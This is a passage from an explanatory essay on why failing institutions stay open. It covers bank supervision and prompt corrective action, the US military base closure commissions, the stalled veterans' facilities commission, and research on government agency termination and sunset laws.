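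Uninsured depositors would probably withdraw their money before an insolvent bank could gamble with it. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) reviewed the evidence on bank failures and concluded that, before deposit insurance, mass withdrawals commonly brought down insolvent banks but rarely strong ones. Insured depositors have little reason to withdraw, so a supervisor usually has to close the bank. The days of the week on which banks fail reflect this change. In *Supervising Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) counted 557 failures of American commercial banks since 2000, and all but 28 happened on a Friday, the day the FDIC prefers for closures. Between 1865 and 1935, failures were spread evenly over the week.

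### Politicians who ask for more time

In 1987 five US senators intervened in an investigation of Lincoln Savings and Loan by the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated savings banks. Lincoln's chairman, Charles Keating, had made $1.3 million in political contributions to the five. Lincoln collapsed in 1989, costing the federal government more than $3 billion. *Elections, political competition and bank failure* (Liu and Ngo, 2014) reports that a Senate ethics inquiry found that three of the senators had "substantially and improperly interfered" and criticized the other two for poor judgment.

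Politicians also delayed the closure of AmTrust, a savings bank in Cleveland. It missed a deadline to raise capital by the end of 2008, and the FDIC tried to seize it in January 2009. A local congressman and the city's mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the FDIC, which took over the bank 11 months later. By then AmTrust's common equity, the owners' stake according to its accounts, had fallen by $667 million in a year, to $276 million. The $276 million was probably much too high, since the failure cost the FDIC $2 billion.

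To see whether such cases are typical, Liu and Ngo studied the timing of bank failures around elections for state governor. A closure hurts local employees, borrowers and shareholders, while the whole country shares the cost of a delay, so local politicians have reason to defend a failing bank. States vote in different years, and the dates are fixed long in advance, so a bank's troubles can't affect them. Using 1,966 failures between 1976 and 2010, Liu and Ngo estimated that a bank was about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before an election than at other times.

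The unadjusted counts differ much less. Between 1976 and 2012, 850 banks failed in the year before an election, 783 in the year after, and 1,840 at other times. Most states elect a governor every four years, so the last figure averages about 920 for each of the other two years. The estimate of 45 percent therefore depends on how Liu and Ngo adjusted for the condition of each bank and of the state's economy. Some adjustment is necessary because most failures came in two crises, and an election may fall near the peak of one. But the adjustment could introduce error.

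The fall in failures was more than twice as large where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the state legislature. It was not statistically significantly different before close elections, when a bank failure might lead to the governor's defeat. Governors may therefore delay closures mainly where the other party lacks the power to stop them. Liu and Ngo do not trace how a governor's wishes reach the federal agencies that help to supervise and close banks.

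Banks can also seek influence directly. *Between capture and discretion* (Ignatowski, Werger and Korte, 2015) followed about 780 American banks from 2003 to 2012. When a bank's capital falls too low, some restrictions apply automatically, but the regulator decides whether to impose more. Banks that had lobbied were 12 percent less likely to receive the extra restrictions. Even small amounts of lobbying seemed to help, which suggests that having a contact mattered more than the amount spent. The effect was similar in size for banks whose directors had worked for a regulator or the government.

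Lobbying did not save banks in the deepest trouble from closure. Ignatowski and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the leniency was inefficient, since lobbyists may give regulators useful information. Banks might start lobbying because they foresee trouble, but the researchers found similar results when they used only lobbying from before the financial crisis.

Some agencies seem to resist politics better than others. In the 1980s the FDIC insured ordinary banks, and a separate fund, the FSLIC, insured savings banks such as Lincoln. *Do financial regulators act in the public's interest?* (2022) compared how the two dealt with failures and found that political support for the industry had limited influence on the FDIC's decisions and more on the FSLIC's.

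### Prompt corrective action

After the savings bank crisis, Congress tried to limit regulators' freedom to delay closing banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 introduced *prompt corrective action*, a closure rule based on a bank's capital, which is roughly what would be left for its owners after it paid its debts. The simplest measure is capital as a share of total assets.

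| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Regulator must order further steps, such as selling shares, merging or replacing executives |
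| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | Regulator must generally take control within 90 days |

The law also uses ratios that give more weight to risky assets, and a bank's worst ratio determines its category. Regulators can extend the 90-day deadline if the FDIC agrees that another action would work better, but they have to justify the extension again every 90 days. After about nine months, they must close the bank unless it meets strict conditions, including a positive net worth and a certificate from senior officials that it is viable. Closure is therefore the default once a bank is critically undercapitalized.

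The rule is meant to close a bank while it still has some capital. In the first example, the bank would become critically undercapitalized when its loans were worth about 97. Selling the loans at that point would repay all the depositors, so the insurer would pay nothing.

Closures have come much later than that. Correia and colleagues report that failures cost the FDIC an average of 22 percent of the failed bank's assets from 1993 to 2007, and 23 percent from 2008 to 2023. Only 5 percent of failures cost it nothing. Some of these losses come from legal fees and from selling to too few bidders, but they are so large that many of the banks had probably used up their capital long before they closed.

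The rule's main weakness is that it depends on the capital a bank reports. Banks have considerable freedom to decide when to admit that a borrower will not repay. Suppose the bank in the example has lost 15 on its loans but admits to losing only 5. It reports loans of 100 and capital of 5, so it counts as well capitalized although it is insolvent by 5. An executive who approved the bad loans has the same reason to hide them as the director of a failing project. A newly appointed executive has less reason to hide them, because she can blame her predecessor.

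Regulators seem to act later when a bank delays admitting its losses. One study of American commercial banks in the crisis of 2007–09 found that regulators were less likely to close a bank, or take severe action against it, if it had been slow to recognize expected losses on its loans.

Regulators have made little use of prompt corrective action. Only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had been subject to it, although more than 80 percent had faced some kind of public enforcement. Correia and colleagues suggest that many banks become critically undercapitalized on paper only shortly before they fail, which leaves regulators too little time to use the procedure.

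### What supervisors know

Supervisors might leave an insolvent bank open because they don't know its condition (their estimate of V in the decision rule is too high) or because they know and are reluctant to act (B is large).

American supervisors give every bank a confidential rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), called CAMELS after the six things it covers, such as capital and management. Of the ratings that failed banks held in their last year, 70 percent were a 5 and only 7 percent were a 1 or a 2. Silicon Valley Bank was an exception, with a rating of 2 when it failed in March 2023. Correia and colleagues conclude that failure rarely surprises supervisors.

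Rimmy Tomy, of the University of Chicago's business school, questions this in a commentary on the paper. Examiners protecting their reputation may give a 5 only when anyone could see that the bank will fail. Tomy also considers predicting failure a year ahead an easy test, because simple accounting ratios can do it. Over the five years before failure, about half of the ratings were still a 1 or a 2. Correia and colleagues found that basic financial figures predict failures several years away better than the ratings do. Supervisors therefore seem to recognize most failing banks eventually, but often late.

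Bank examiners help produce the evidence on which closure depends. After an inspection, they can make a bank correct accounts it has already submitted. In the quarter after an inspection, a bank within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising its reported capital down and a 3 percent chance of revising it up. At a typical failing bank, capital fell by about 9 percent of assets in the five years before failure, and corrections to earlier accounts made up about 4 of those 9 percentage points.

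The July 2026 revision of *Supervising Failing Banks* gives more prominence to the point that the hard information about capital on which supervisors close banks is partly the result of supervision. Suppose a bank reports loans of 100 and capital of 5, and an examiner makes it write the loans down to 96. Its reported capital falls to 1, or about 1 percent of assets, and the 1991 law gives regulators 90 days to act. If the examiner had accepted the bank's own figure, the law would have required nothing. The law therefore restricts regulators' discretion over closure but leaves examiners a good deal of discretion over the figures that lead to it.

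### A natural experiment with examiners

State and federal examiners use this discretion differently. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) compared the ratings the two gave the same banks and found that federal examiners were systematically tougher. Tomy suggests that state examiners may worry more about local jobs and credit.

Federal examiners tend to take over when a bank gets into trouble, so simply comparing banks with federal and state examiners would be misleading. Federal examiners lead about 60 percent of all inspections, but 87 percent of those in a bank's last year before failure. Correia and colleagues avoided this problem by using a rotation rule. At healthy state banks with less than $10 billion in assets, state and federal examiners often take turns leading the inspection, every 12 or 18 months.

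The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, at the start of the worst part of the financial crisis. If state examiners had led a bank's last inspection before that date, federal examiners were due to lead the next one. The order did not depend on the bank's condition, and the banks due for state and federal inspections had similar size, capital, profits and ratings. Examiners were short of time during the crisis and concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled, so a bank whose first inspection after Lehman's failure was strict received more strict inspections later.

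Correia and colleagues followed about 3,600 banks until the end of 2013. They compared banks that had at least one federal inspection in the 18 months after Lehman's failure with banks that had none, and used the rotation to remove the effect of examiners choosing to inspect troubled banks.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of strict supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 3 or worse | 21% | +9.5 points |
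| Any public enforcement action | 18% | +5.7 points |
| Prompt corrective action | 1.8% | +1.1 points |
| Failure | 3.4% | +3.2 points |
| Time from Lehman's failure to closure, failed banks only | 962 days | −432 days |
| FDIC's loss as a share of assets, failed banks only | 22% | −9.2 points |
| Growth in lending | 14% | −5.8 points |

Strict supervision therefore made closure much more likely, and the effect was largest where house prices had fallen most. Correia and colleagues infer that lenient supervisors left some banks open even though stricter supervisors closed others in equally bad condition. The results for speed and for the FDIC's losses are less certain, because only 116 of the banks failed. The estimated effect on losses was barely statistically significant at the 10 percent level.

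By the paper's calculations, closing banks sooner explains at most about a third of the lower losses. Strictly supervised banks had also paid out less to shareholders, by about 1.4 percent of the banks' pre-crisis assets. Their accounts may have been more accurate, and accurate accounts make a failed bank easier to sell. Strict supervisors may also have closed healthier banks, which would have cost less to close anyway.

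The lower loss is per failed bank, and strict supervisors closed more banks. Suppose strict and lenient supervisors each oversee 1,000 banks, all with assets of 100. At the averages in the table, 50 banks fail in the strict group, with an average loss of 19.6, and 18 fail in the lenient group, with an average loss of 28.8. The insurer then pays 980 for the strict group and about 520 for the lenient one. On these figures, strict supervision saves the insurer money only if the banks that lenient supervisors left open cost it a lot more after 2013. Strict supervision may have other benefits, such as less money lost on bad loans, that don't appear in the insurer's accounts.

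The effect on capital also shows why regulators should be careful with reported figures. Strictly supervised banks kept more of their earnings but reported less capital, by 0.3 percent of assets. Correia and colleagues infer that leniently supervised banks were overstating theirs. Suppose two banks each have true capital of 4 percent of assets. The first has a lenient supervisor, pays its shareholders 1.4 percent and reports capital of 9 percent, although it has only 2.6 percent left. The second has a strict supervisor, pays its shareholders nothing and reports 8.7 percent. A rule based on reported capital would close the second bank first, even though it has more true capital.

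Correia and colleagues say they can't judge whether supervisors close too many banks or too few, and Tomy makes the same point. Most of the banks they studied were small and got into trouble through bad loans, so the results may not apply to large banks or to banks that, like Silicon Valley Bank, took big losses when interest rates rose.

### The case for waiting

Closing a bank can hurt businesses that depend on it for loans, particularly if no other bank knows them well. By the end of 2013, lending had grown by 5.8 percentage points less at strictly supervised banks, and they had cut branches and staff. Some of this reduction in lending may have been useful, because a strict examiner may stop a bank from hiding a bad loan by lending the borrower more money to keep up the payments. But Correia and colleagues also found less lending to businesses, which had defaulted less often than property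 borrowers in the crisis, so some sound borrowers probably lost credit. The difference in lending had largely disappeared by the end of 2018.

A troubled bank may also recover. Banks with the worst rating had about a 30 percent chance of failing within three years, so a regulator who closed them all immediately would close many that might have survived. Some survivors, though, may have been insolvent banks that regulators had left open.

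Waiting is most attractive when many banks are in trouble at once. The FDIC usually sells a failed bank to another bank, and a crisis leaves few buyers. Failed banks attracted only a third to a half as many bidders in 2009–11 as in 2012–14. In the first example, closing the bank cost the insurer 5 because a buyer paid 90 for the loans, while waiting cost it an average of 12. If every other bank is also in trouble and nobody will pay more than 75, closing the bank costs 20, so the regulator should wait even though the owners will gamble.

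In 2007 the economists Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed that this creates a commitment problem. If regulators close a bank that fails alone but are lenient when many fail together, banks have a reason to take the same risks as each other. Suppose property and farming each have a 10 percent chance of collapsing, independently of each other. Two banks fail together 1 percent of the time if one lends to property companies and the other to farmers, but 10 percent of the time if both lend to property companies. If the owners of an insolvent bank expect to gain 3 when it stays open, copying the other bank raises the average value of leniency to them from 0.03 to 0.3.

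The regulator would like to discourage the banks from lending to the same industry by threatening to close both if both fail. But closing them would then cost 20 each and waiting would cost 12 each, so it won't carry out the threat, and the banks know it. They do have one reason to lend to different industries. If one bank fails and the other survives, the survivor may be able to buy its rival cheaply.

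The FDIC's record in the 1980s fits this pattern. *Do financial regulators act in the public's interest?* estimates that a failing bank had a 25 percent chance of receiving financial help from the FDIC when the economy was in serious trouble, and a 3 percent chance otherwise. The FDIC may have been right to help in each crisis, but any bank that noticed this difference had less reason to avoid failing at the same time as its rivals.

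Banks may also have less reason to raise capital if they doubt that the supervisor will force them to. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2020), in *Bank Capital Forbearance and Serial Gambling*, model a supervisor who can force weak banks to raise capital but faces political and financial costs for doing so. In their model, when banks doubt the supervisor will act, more of them stay weak. The supervisor then has more banks to deal with, which can lead to extreme forbearance and very costly failures.

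### Changes to American supervision since 2025

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve, which supervises many American banks, issued new operating principles for its supervisors. Its *Supervisory Developments* says the resulting changes help it identify threats early and require timely and proportionate action. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve updated the principles to clarify when supervisors should formally tell a bank to correct a problem. It also planned to reorganize its supervision unit from 12 July 2026 to focus on core financial risks, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks*.

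These changes could make insolvent banks easier or harder to close. Examiners who spend less time on other matters could check more loans and find more hidden losses. But if the new standards make examiners hesitate to criticize a bank before a problem is certain, insolvent banks could become harder to close.

Regulators have also lowered the minimum for a simple capital ratio that small banks can choose to follow instead of several complicated ones. It fell from 9 to 8 percent on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). A bank at the new minimum can absorb one percentage point less in losses before it becomes undercapitalized than one at the old minimum. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators proposed broader revisions to capital requirements for banks of all sizes. The Federal Reserve has also revised how it rates large banks. Orrick reports that the share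 rated well managed rose after the new system took effect in January 2026, though this may reflect the new ratings more than any change in the banks.

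## Military bases and the closure commissions

Politicians defend local military bases much as they defend local banks, and members of the US Congress also write the laws on closing bases. By the late 1980s most members agreed that the country had too many bases, yet no major base had closed for more than ten years.

### Why each base survives

Suppose three districts, A, B and C, each have a base that the armed forces no longer need. Each base costs taxpayers 60 a year, or 20 per district, and brings 45 a year in wages and trade to the district around it.

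| Bases closed | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's only | −25 | +20 | +20 | +15 |
| A's and B's | −5 | −5 | +40 | +30 |
| All three | +15 | +15 | +15 | +45 |

Every district would gain 15 if all three bases closed. But suppose the districts' representatives vote on one base at a time, starting with A's. Once that base has closed, the representatives of B and C can use their two votes to protect each other's bases. Their districts then gain 20 each, more than the 15 from closing all three. A's representative foresees this and refuses to go first, as would either of the other two.

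Voters make the problem worse. A representative whose base closes may lose her seat over the lost 45, while hardly anyone notices a tax saving of 20. Real savings are spread much more thinly, since a base that costs $100 million a year costs each American about 30 cents. All three representatives are safest if they promise one another that no base will close.

### The 1977 restrictions

Until the 1960s, presidents and defence secretaries closed bases largely as they liked. *Running for Cover* (Brito 2010) reports that the Department of Defense announced 954 changes to its bases between 1960 and 1969 and completed all but two. Members of Congress complained that they heard about closures too late to stop them.

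A law that Congress made permanent in 1977 gave a base's defenders time to oppose its closure. The Defense Department had to tell Congress as soon as a major base became a candidate for closure, study the likely effects, including those on the environment, and then wait. Richard Armey, a congressman and former economics professor, explained how defenders could use the environmental study. It could take two years and cost over $1 million, and any well-organized group could then ask a court to order a new one. If a court rejected the first two studies, the three together could take up to six years, plus the time spent in court.

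No major base closed between 1977 and 1988. Members of Congress could protect wasteful bases by saying they were defending the environment.

Members of Congress also had a legitimate reason to distrust the executive, because a president who could close any base could use that power to punish opponents. President Nixon reportedly closed bases in Massachusetts in 1973 because it was the only state that had voted against him. In 1985, some suggested that the defence secretary had threatened to close bases in the districts of members who opposed the president's budget.

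### How a closure commission works

In 1987 Armey proposed that an independent commission name bases for closure and the defence secretary choose among them. The House of Representatives rejected this by 197 votes to 192, partly because the secretary could still have spared the president's friends. Armey's second proposal, which passed in 1988, required the secretary to accept all of the commission's choices or none.

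The first commission chose the bases itself. In the later rounds the Pentagon made the first list, and the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* describes the procedure that developed:

1. The Pentagon compares its bases with the forces it expects to need over the next 20 years. It sends the commission a list of bases to close or "realign", which usually means moving units elsewhere.
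2. The commission holds hearings, visits bases and adds or removes names, typically over four months. The president appoints its members with the Senate's consent.
3. The president approves the whole list or returns it to the commission for changes. If he does not send an approved list to Congress by a deadline, the round ends.
4. Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list by a joint resolution. Otherwise the Pentagon must start the closures within two years and finish within six.

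Because the list is a single package, nobody can rescue bases one at a time. In the example, B and C could no longer close only A's base. The commission also shifted the burden of proof from the Pentagon, which had to justify closing a base under the 1977 law, to the base's defenders, who had to justify keeping it.

### Silent approval

The commission's list took effect unless both houses of Congress passed a resolution against it and the president signed that resolution. Brito calls this procedure *silent approval*. A president who had just approved the list would presumably veto such a resolution, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Many accounts say that Congress had to give the list an up-or-down vote, but Brito points out that this is only partly true, because the closures did not need a vote in their favour.

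| | Congress must approve the list | List takes effect unless Congress rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | Bases stay open | Bases close |
| Votes needed to save the bases, if everyone votes and the president supports the list | 218 in the House or 51 in the Senate | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate |

Suppose that 120 members of the House have a base on the closure list and another 120 owe them favours. Their 240 votes would be enough to defeat a list that needed the House's approval, but 50 too few to override a presidential veto.

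Congress did usually vote, because a member with a threatened base would introduce a resolution of disapproval. In 1989 the House rejected one by 381 votes to 43. But members who voted against the resolution were only declining to save other members' bases. Downsizing Government's *That's Not How the BRAC Commission Worked* argues that politicians find it much harder to go on record in favour of painful measures than to let them take effect.

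Silent approval also lets a member fight for her base without saving it. Senator Phil Gramm of Texas, an early supporter of the idea, said he would plead for a Texas base and then lie down in front of the bulldozers, with a trusted aide ready to drag him away. Texans would say "he was with us until the last second". Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania came close to this. He voted to create a new commission, and when it chose the Philadelphia naval shipyard, he fought the closure all the way to the Supreme Court and argued the case himself. He lost, but people at home praised him for trying.

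The procedure works best if members agree to it before they know which bases will close. Suppose districts A, B and C draw lots to close one of their three bases. Each district has two chances in three of gaining 20 and one in three of losing 25, an average gain of 5, so all three might agree. After the draw, the loser would want to withdraw. In 1988 some members could guess that their bases were in danger, and they opposed the bill, but most could not be sure.

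### Closures and savings

Congress authorized rounds of base closures in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. *Military Base Closures* (Lockwood, 2002) reports that the first four commissions recommended closing 97 major bases. *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (Tilghman, 2025) reports that the five rounds reduced the Defense Department's infrastructure by an average of 5 percent per round, measured by what it would cost to rebuild.

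The end of the Cold War, a defence budget that had been shrinking since the mid-1980s, and large deficits that made waste embarrassing also contributed to the closures. But Tilghman notes that the Pentagon has rarely used its ordinary powers, which the 1977 law still restricts, to close bases. Large closures stopped when Congress introduced those restrictions, resumed with the commissions and largely stopped again after the last commission, which is good evidence that the procedure mattered.

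The savings from the closures are uncertain. The five rounds had cost $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50 percent more than the commissions' estimate of $43 billion. The Pentagon says they save $12 billion a year, but GAO concluded in 2022 that the estimates were probably out of date, and the Pentagon admitted that its records were incomplete. Savings of $12 billion a year would repay the costs in a little over five years. Even if the true figure is half that, repayment would take almost eleven years, which would still be a reasonable investment for bases that might otherwise stay open for decades.

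### Influence on the lists

Once Congress could no longer easily save individual bases, their defenders began lobbying the people who wrote the closure lists. In 1993 someone leaked the Pentagon's draft list to the New York Times about a week before the commission was due to receive the official one. Members of Congress lobbied hard, and the Pentagon removed three California bases from the list. Two of them, McClellan Air Force Base and the Long Beach shipyard, were on the closure list in the next round, so the lobbying may have delayed their closure by only two years.

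The commissions of 1991, 1993 and 1995 also took 18 major bases off the Pentagon's closure lists, according to a dissertation by Brian Kehl that Brito relies on. Sixteen of those bases were represented by a senator on one of the Senate's two main defence panels.

Senators from states with many bases are especially likely to want seats on those panels, so this pattern may not show favouritism. If half of the listed bases had a senator on them, chance would produce 16 or more out of 18 less than once in 1,000 tries. If 70 percent had one, it would happen about 6 percent of the time. Kehl's count is therefore strong evidence of favouritism only if the true share was well below 70 percent. The commissioners may also have had good military reasons to spare some of the bases.

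Speed had protected the first commission. It reported less than ten weeks after the law passed, although its members had been at work since May. By 2005 states had years to prepare. Texas set up a "BRAC Response Strike Force", Illinois spent $3 million on lobbying, and other states and towns hired retired officers and even former commissioners. Such spending can be worthwhile for a state even if it rarely succeeds. For a base that brings in $100 million a year, spending $3 million pays for itself within a year if it raises the base's chance of survival by 3 percentage points. But when every state spends this way, much of the spending cancels out, as it did for the two employees competing for one post.

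The 2005 commission took several important bases off the closure list, including the submarine base at New London, Connecticut, the Portsmouth shipyard in Maine and Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. The bases' defenders may have had a good case. According to Tilghman, the commission found that the Pentagon had "vastly overestimated" the savings from its whole list, partly because it counted as savings the pay of service members it planned to move to other jobs. The military would still have to pay them, so a local lobbyist who pointed this out would have given the commission useful information.

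### Rising costs in the 2005 round

The Pentagon used the 2005 round mainly to reorganize its forces rather than to save money. GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) compares the commission's estimates with the Pentagon's later figures.

| | Commission's estimate, 2005 | Pentagon's figures for 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost | $21 billion | $35.1 billion |
| Yearly savings | $4.2 billion | $3.8 billion |
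| Net value over 20 years | $35.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Recommendations expected to lose money over 20 years | 30 of 182 | 75 of 182 |

Most of the increase came from construction. The cost of moving the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, rose from $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion, partly because the agency asked for additional buildings it considered essential. When the Army closed Fort Monmouth in New Jersey, it decided to build new facilities elsewhere instead of renovating and sharing existing ones, according to GAO. The largest increase, more than $1.7 billion, came from closing the Walter Reed hospital in Washington and expanding others nearby. ENR, a construction magazine, reported that an advisory panel had recommended making the replacements "world-class".

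Organizations that had to leave their old sites could still ask for better new ones, and the Pentagon's September 2011 deadline for finishing the moves weakened its bargaining position. The organizations were not necessarily resisting closure, since the original estimates may have been too low.

The all-or-nothing rule made these mistakes harder to correct, because the law required the Pentagon to carry out the whole list even if the expected cost of a move doubled. Allowing it to drop the worst recommendations would have saved money but also given every base's defenders a reason to inflate the cost of leaving. Some of the 75 loss-making recommendations may still have been worthwhile, because the law put military value ahead of savings.

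### No new round since 2005

The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures in its budget requests for each year from 2013 to 2018, and Congress refused every time. *Inhofe* (Gould, 2017) reported that James Inhofe, a senior Republican senator, called the 2017 request "a bad idea", although a leading Democrat supported it. *Pentagon* (Dickstein, 2017) attributed the resistance to the high cost of the 2005 round and to members' fears for their communities. A defence analyst arguing for closures told Dickstein that a new round would produce only "a small number of losers, whose concern is actually acute", which also describes why members resist closures.

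Congress also had reason to doubt the Pentagon's figures. In 2017 the Pentagon said that 22 percent of its infrastructure was surplus, but GAO found the analysis too inaccurate to give a reasonable estimate. In its next report, in 2020, the Pentagon explained that if each of 14 battalion headquarters is 20 percent empty, the unused space adds up to nearly three headquarters, yet no building has room for another battalion. In a briefing that reached Congress in January 2025, the Army reported about 2 million square feet of surplus space and a shortage of about the same size. Demolishing or converting buildings could solve some of this problem without closing a base.

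Tilghman reports that, as of May 2025, the Pentagon had not requested a new round of base closures since 2017. Members of Congress have continued to protect individual sites. Military Times' *Congress to require greater oversight of military health restructuring* (2025) describes a defence bill, released that December, that would require senior officers to review any plan to change a military hospital. Several members had objected to possible cuts at hospitals in their own states or districts.

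In 2026 the Pentagon asked for the power to sell property and lease back what it still needs for up to 50 years, giving congressional committees only 14 days' notice of a sale, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Submits Legislative Proposal to Sell Military Property to Fund Golden Dome*. This would restore some of the discretion that Congress took away in 1977, though the power would expire after five years.

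The Pentagon has also invited states to compete for a planned new base, which would be the first built in the United States since the 1980s (Federal News Network, *Pentagon wants states to bid on the 'next great American base'*, 2026). Proposals are due by 1 December.

### The veterans' facilities commission

Congress tried a similar procedure for veterans' hospitals and clinics. The VA MISSION Act of 2018 provided for a nine-member commission to review proposals from the Department of Veterans Affairs. If the president approved the commission's list, it would take effect unless Congress rejected all of it.

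The department published its proposals in March 2022, before the Senate had confirmed any commissioners, so senators could see which facilities in their own states might close or shrink. In June a bipartisan group that included Jon Tester, chairman of the Senate's veterans' committee, said it would not support the process. The group argued that the proposals would harm veterans in rural and urban areas. The Senate never confirmed the commissioners, so the commission could not begin work.

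In the example, this is like showing A, B and C the result of the draw before asking them to take part. Silent approval could not help, because it applied only at the last step. At the confirmation step, senators could save the hospitals by doing nothing. In 2005, a senator from Mississippi had similarly held up the nominations to the base commission. President George W. Bush got around him by appointing the commissioners while the Senate was in recess.

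The senators may also have disagreed with the aim. According to a commentary from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, the base commissions worked because everyone involved accepted that closures were good for the country and local interests were the only obstacle. Neither was true of veterans' hospitals. Many opponents objected to closing hospitals anywhere, because they thought it would push veterans into private care.

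## Government agencies and sunset laws

Senators kept the veterans' hospitals open by not acting. Inaction always protects most government agencies in this way, because they stay open until somebody passes a law or signs an order to close them. Political scientists long believed that such agencies almost never close.

### How long agencies live

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the agencies inside the US executive departments in 1923 and 1973 and found that only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15 percent, had disappeared. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created after 1945 and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62 percent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* correctly gives it as 59 percent. Kaufman's agencies closed at a rate of about 0.3 percent a year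 and Lewis's at about 3.9 percent.

Much of this gap arises because they counted different agencies. Kaufman's comparison omits an office that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943, because it did not exist at either of the dates he compared. Many offices were similarly short-lived. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 federal bodies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term and found that about half lasted no more than 12 years. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may close more often.

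| Study | Agencies followed | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | In executive departments in 1923 | 15% by 1973 |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–36 | 75% by 2007 |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–97 | 59% by 1997 |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of roughly the same agencies, without temporary ones | 57% by 1997 |

The last row comes from *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004). Excluding agencies that Congress or the president had always meant to be temporary hardly changes the result.

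### Agencies that end while their work continues

The high rates also depend on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed together, even if its staff and some of its work continued, but not if it only changed its name or moved intact into a larger agency. Boin and colleagues counted every merger and every split.

In 1995 Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months. The same year it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage, and gave its remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Each counts as one termination. Four older law enforcement agencies ended when the government formed the Drug Enforcement Administration. They count as four terminations, even though the government was expanding their work.

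Texas has abolished 42 agencies outright and moved the functions of another 54 elsewhere. If the 251 federal agencies that Lewis counted as closed divided in the same proportion, the work ended at only about 110 of them, or 26 percent of all the agencies he followed. Federal closures may not divide that way, but the 59 percent closure rate clearly overstates how often the government stops doing something.

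In a merger, an agency's director may lose her post while most of her staff transfer to the merged agency. Employees who expect a merger have less reason to resist than those who expect to lose their jobs.

### What protects an agency

Lewis estimated that agencies created by law were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. Normally only Congress can repeal a law, while a president or department head can reverse an earlier order alone. Congress may also pass laws mainly for the agencies it values most, in which case some of their protection comes from its support rather than their legal form.

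An agency's risk of closure rose by about two thirds when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because the agency's supporters were then less likely to control a branch that could block its closure. Lewis concludes that agencies are most vulnerable when their opponents take full control of the government.

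Some agencies close for reasons other than political opposition. Democrats set up the New Deal bodies that Boin and colleagues studied and also abolished 83 percent of those that ended. Some had finished their work. The eight that provided relief during the Depression lasted eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest.

Legislators often defend an agency because they or their committees helped create it. The public administration scholar Paul Light told Government Executive's *Flattening Government* (2011) that proposals to merge programmes "bring out the mothers and fathers in great distress". An agency's clients, such as farmers who receive its payments, can also lobby for it. Several political scientists predicted that an agency's risk of closure would fall every year as it gained such clients.

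Carpenter and Lewis found instead that an agency's risk of closure rises at first, peaks between about five and twelve years, and then falls. They explain the rise by what politicians learn about the agency. Suppose half of new agencies are bad, and that a bad agency has a 30 percent chance of a scandal each year while a good one has a 10 percent chance. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they are at least 80 percent sure that it is bad. One scandal in the first year raises the probability that the agency is bad from 50 to 75 percent, which is not enough to close it. A second scandal by the fifth year is enough. The risk of closure is therefore zero in the first year, 5 percent in the second, and almost 10 percent in the fifth. An agency that has had at most one scandal in its first five years has a good enough record to survive the next one.

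The later fall in risk fits this theory, but it would also occur if agencies gained powerful clients as they aged. Carpenter and Lewis had no measure of support from interest groups, so they could not separate the two explanations.

They also found that agencies were safer when the government had a large deficit, although politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Suppose closing an agency costs 30 this year in severance pay, moving expenses and favours to its defenders, and saves 10 a year from next year. The closure would pay for itself in three years but increase this year's deficit. The saving may also be small if another agency has to take over the work. In 1996 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that abolishing her department would save little. She cited an earlier official study that found savings of only $3.5 million, from eliminating the secretary's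 own office. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but most of the department's duties would have continued.

The result for deficits is less certain than the others. Governments with money to spend may create large new agencies that absorb small ones, and each absorption counts as a termination. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies, the effect of the deficit shrank, and in one of their three models it was no longer statistically significant.

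Staff can make closing an agency more expensive by demanding compensation or resisting through their unions. The evidence for this is indirect. Agencies were more likely to close when unemployment was high, and Carpenter and Lewis suggest that unions may bargain less effectively then.

### Making closure the default

A *sunset law* ends an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The agency's defenders then have to get a law passed to keep it, instead of just blocking any law that would abolish it.

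Suppose a law needs the agreement of two legislative chambers and a governor, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of supporting a particular agency. Under ordinary law, the agency ends only if all three oppose it, a 0.8 percent chance (0.2³). Under a sunset law, it ends unless all three support it, a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³). The actual effect should be much smaller because politicians bargain, and one who dislikes an agency may agree to renew it in return for changes.

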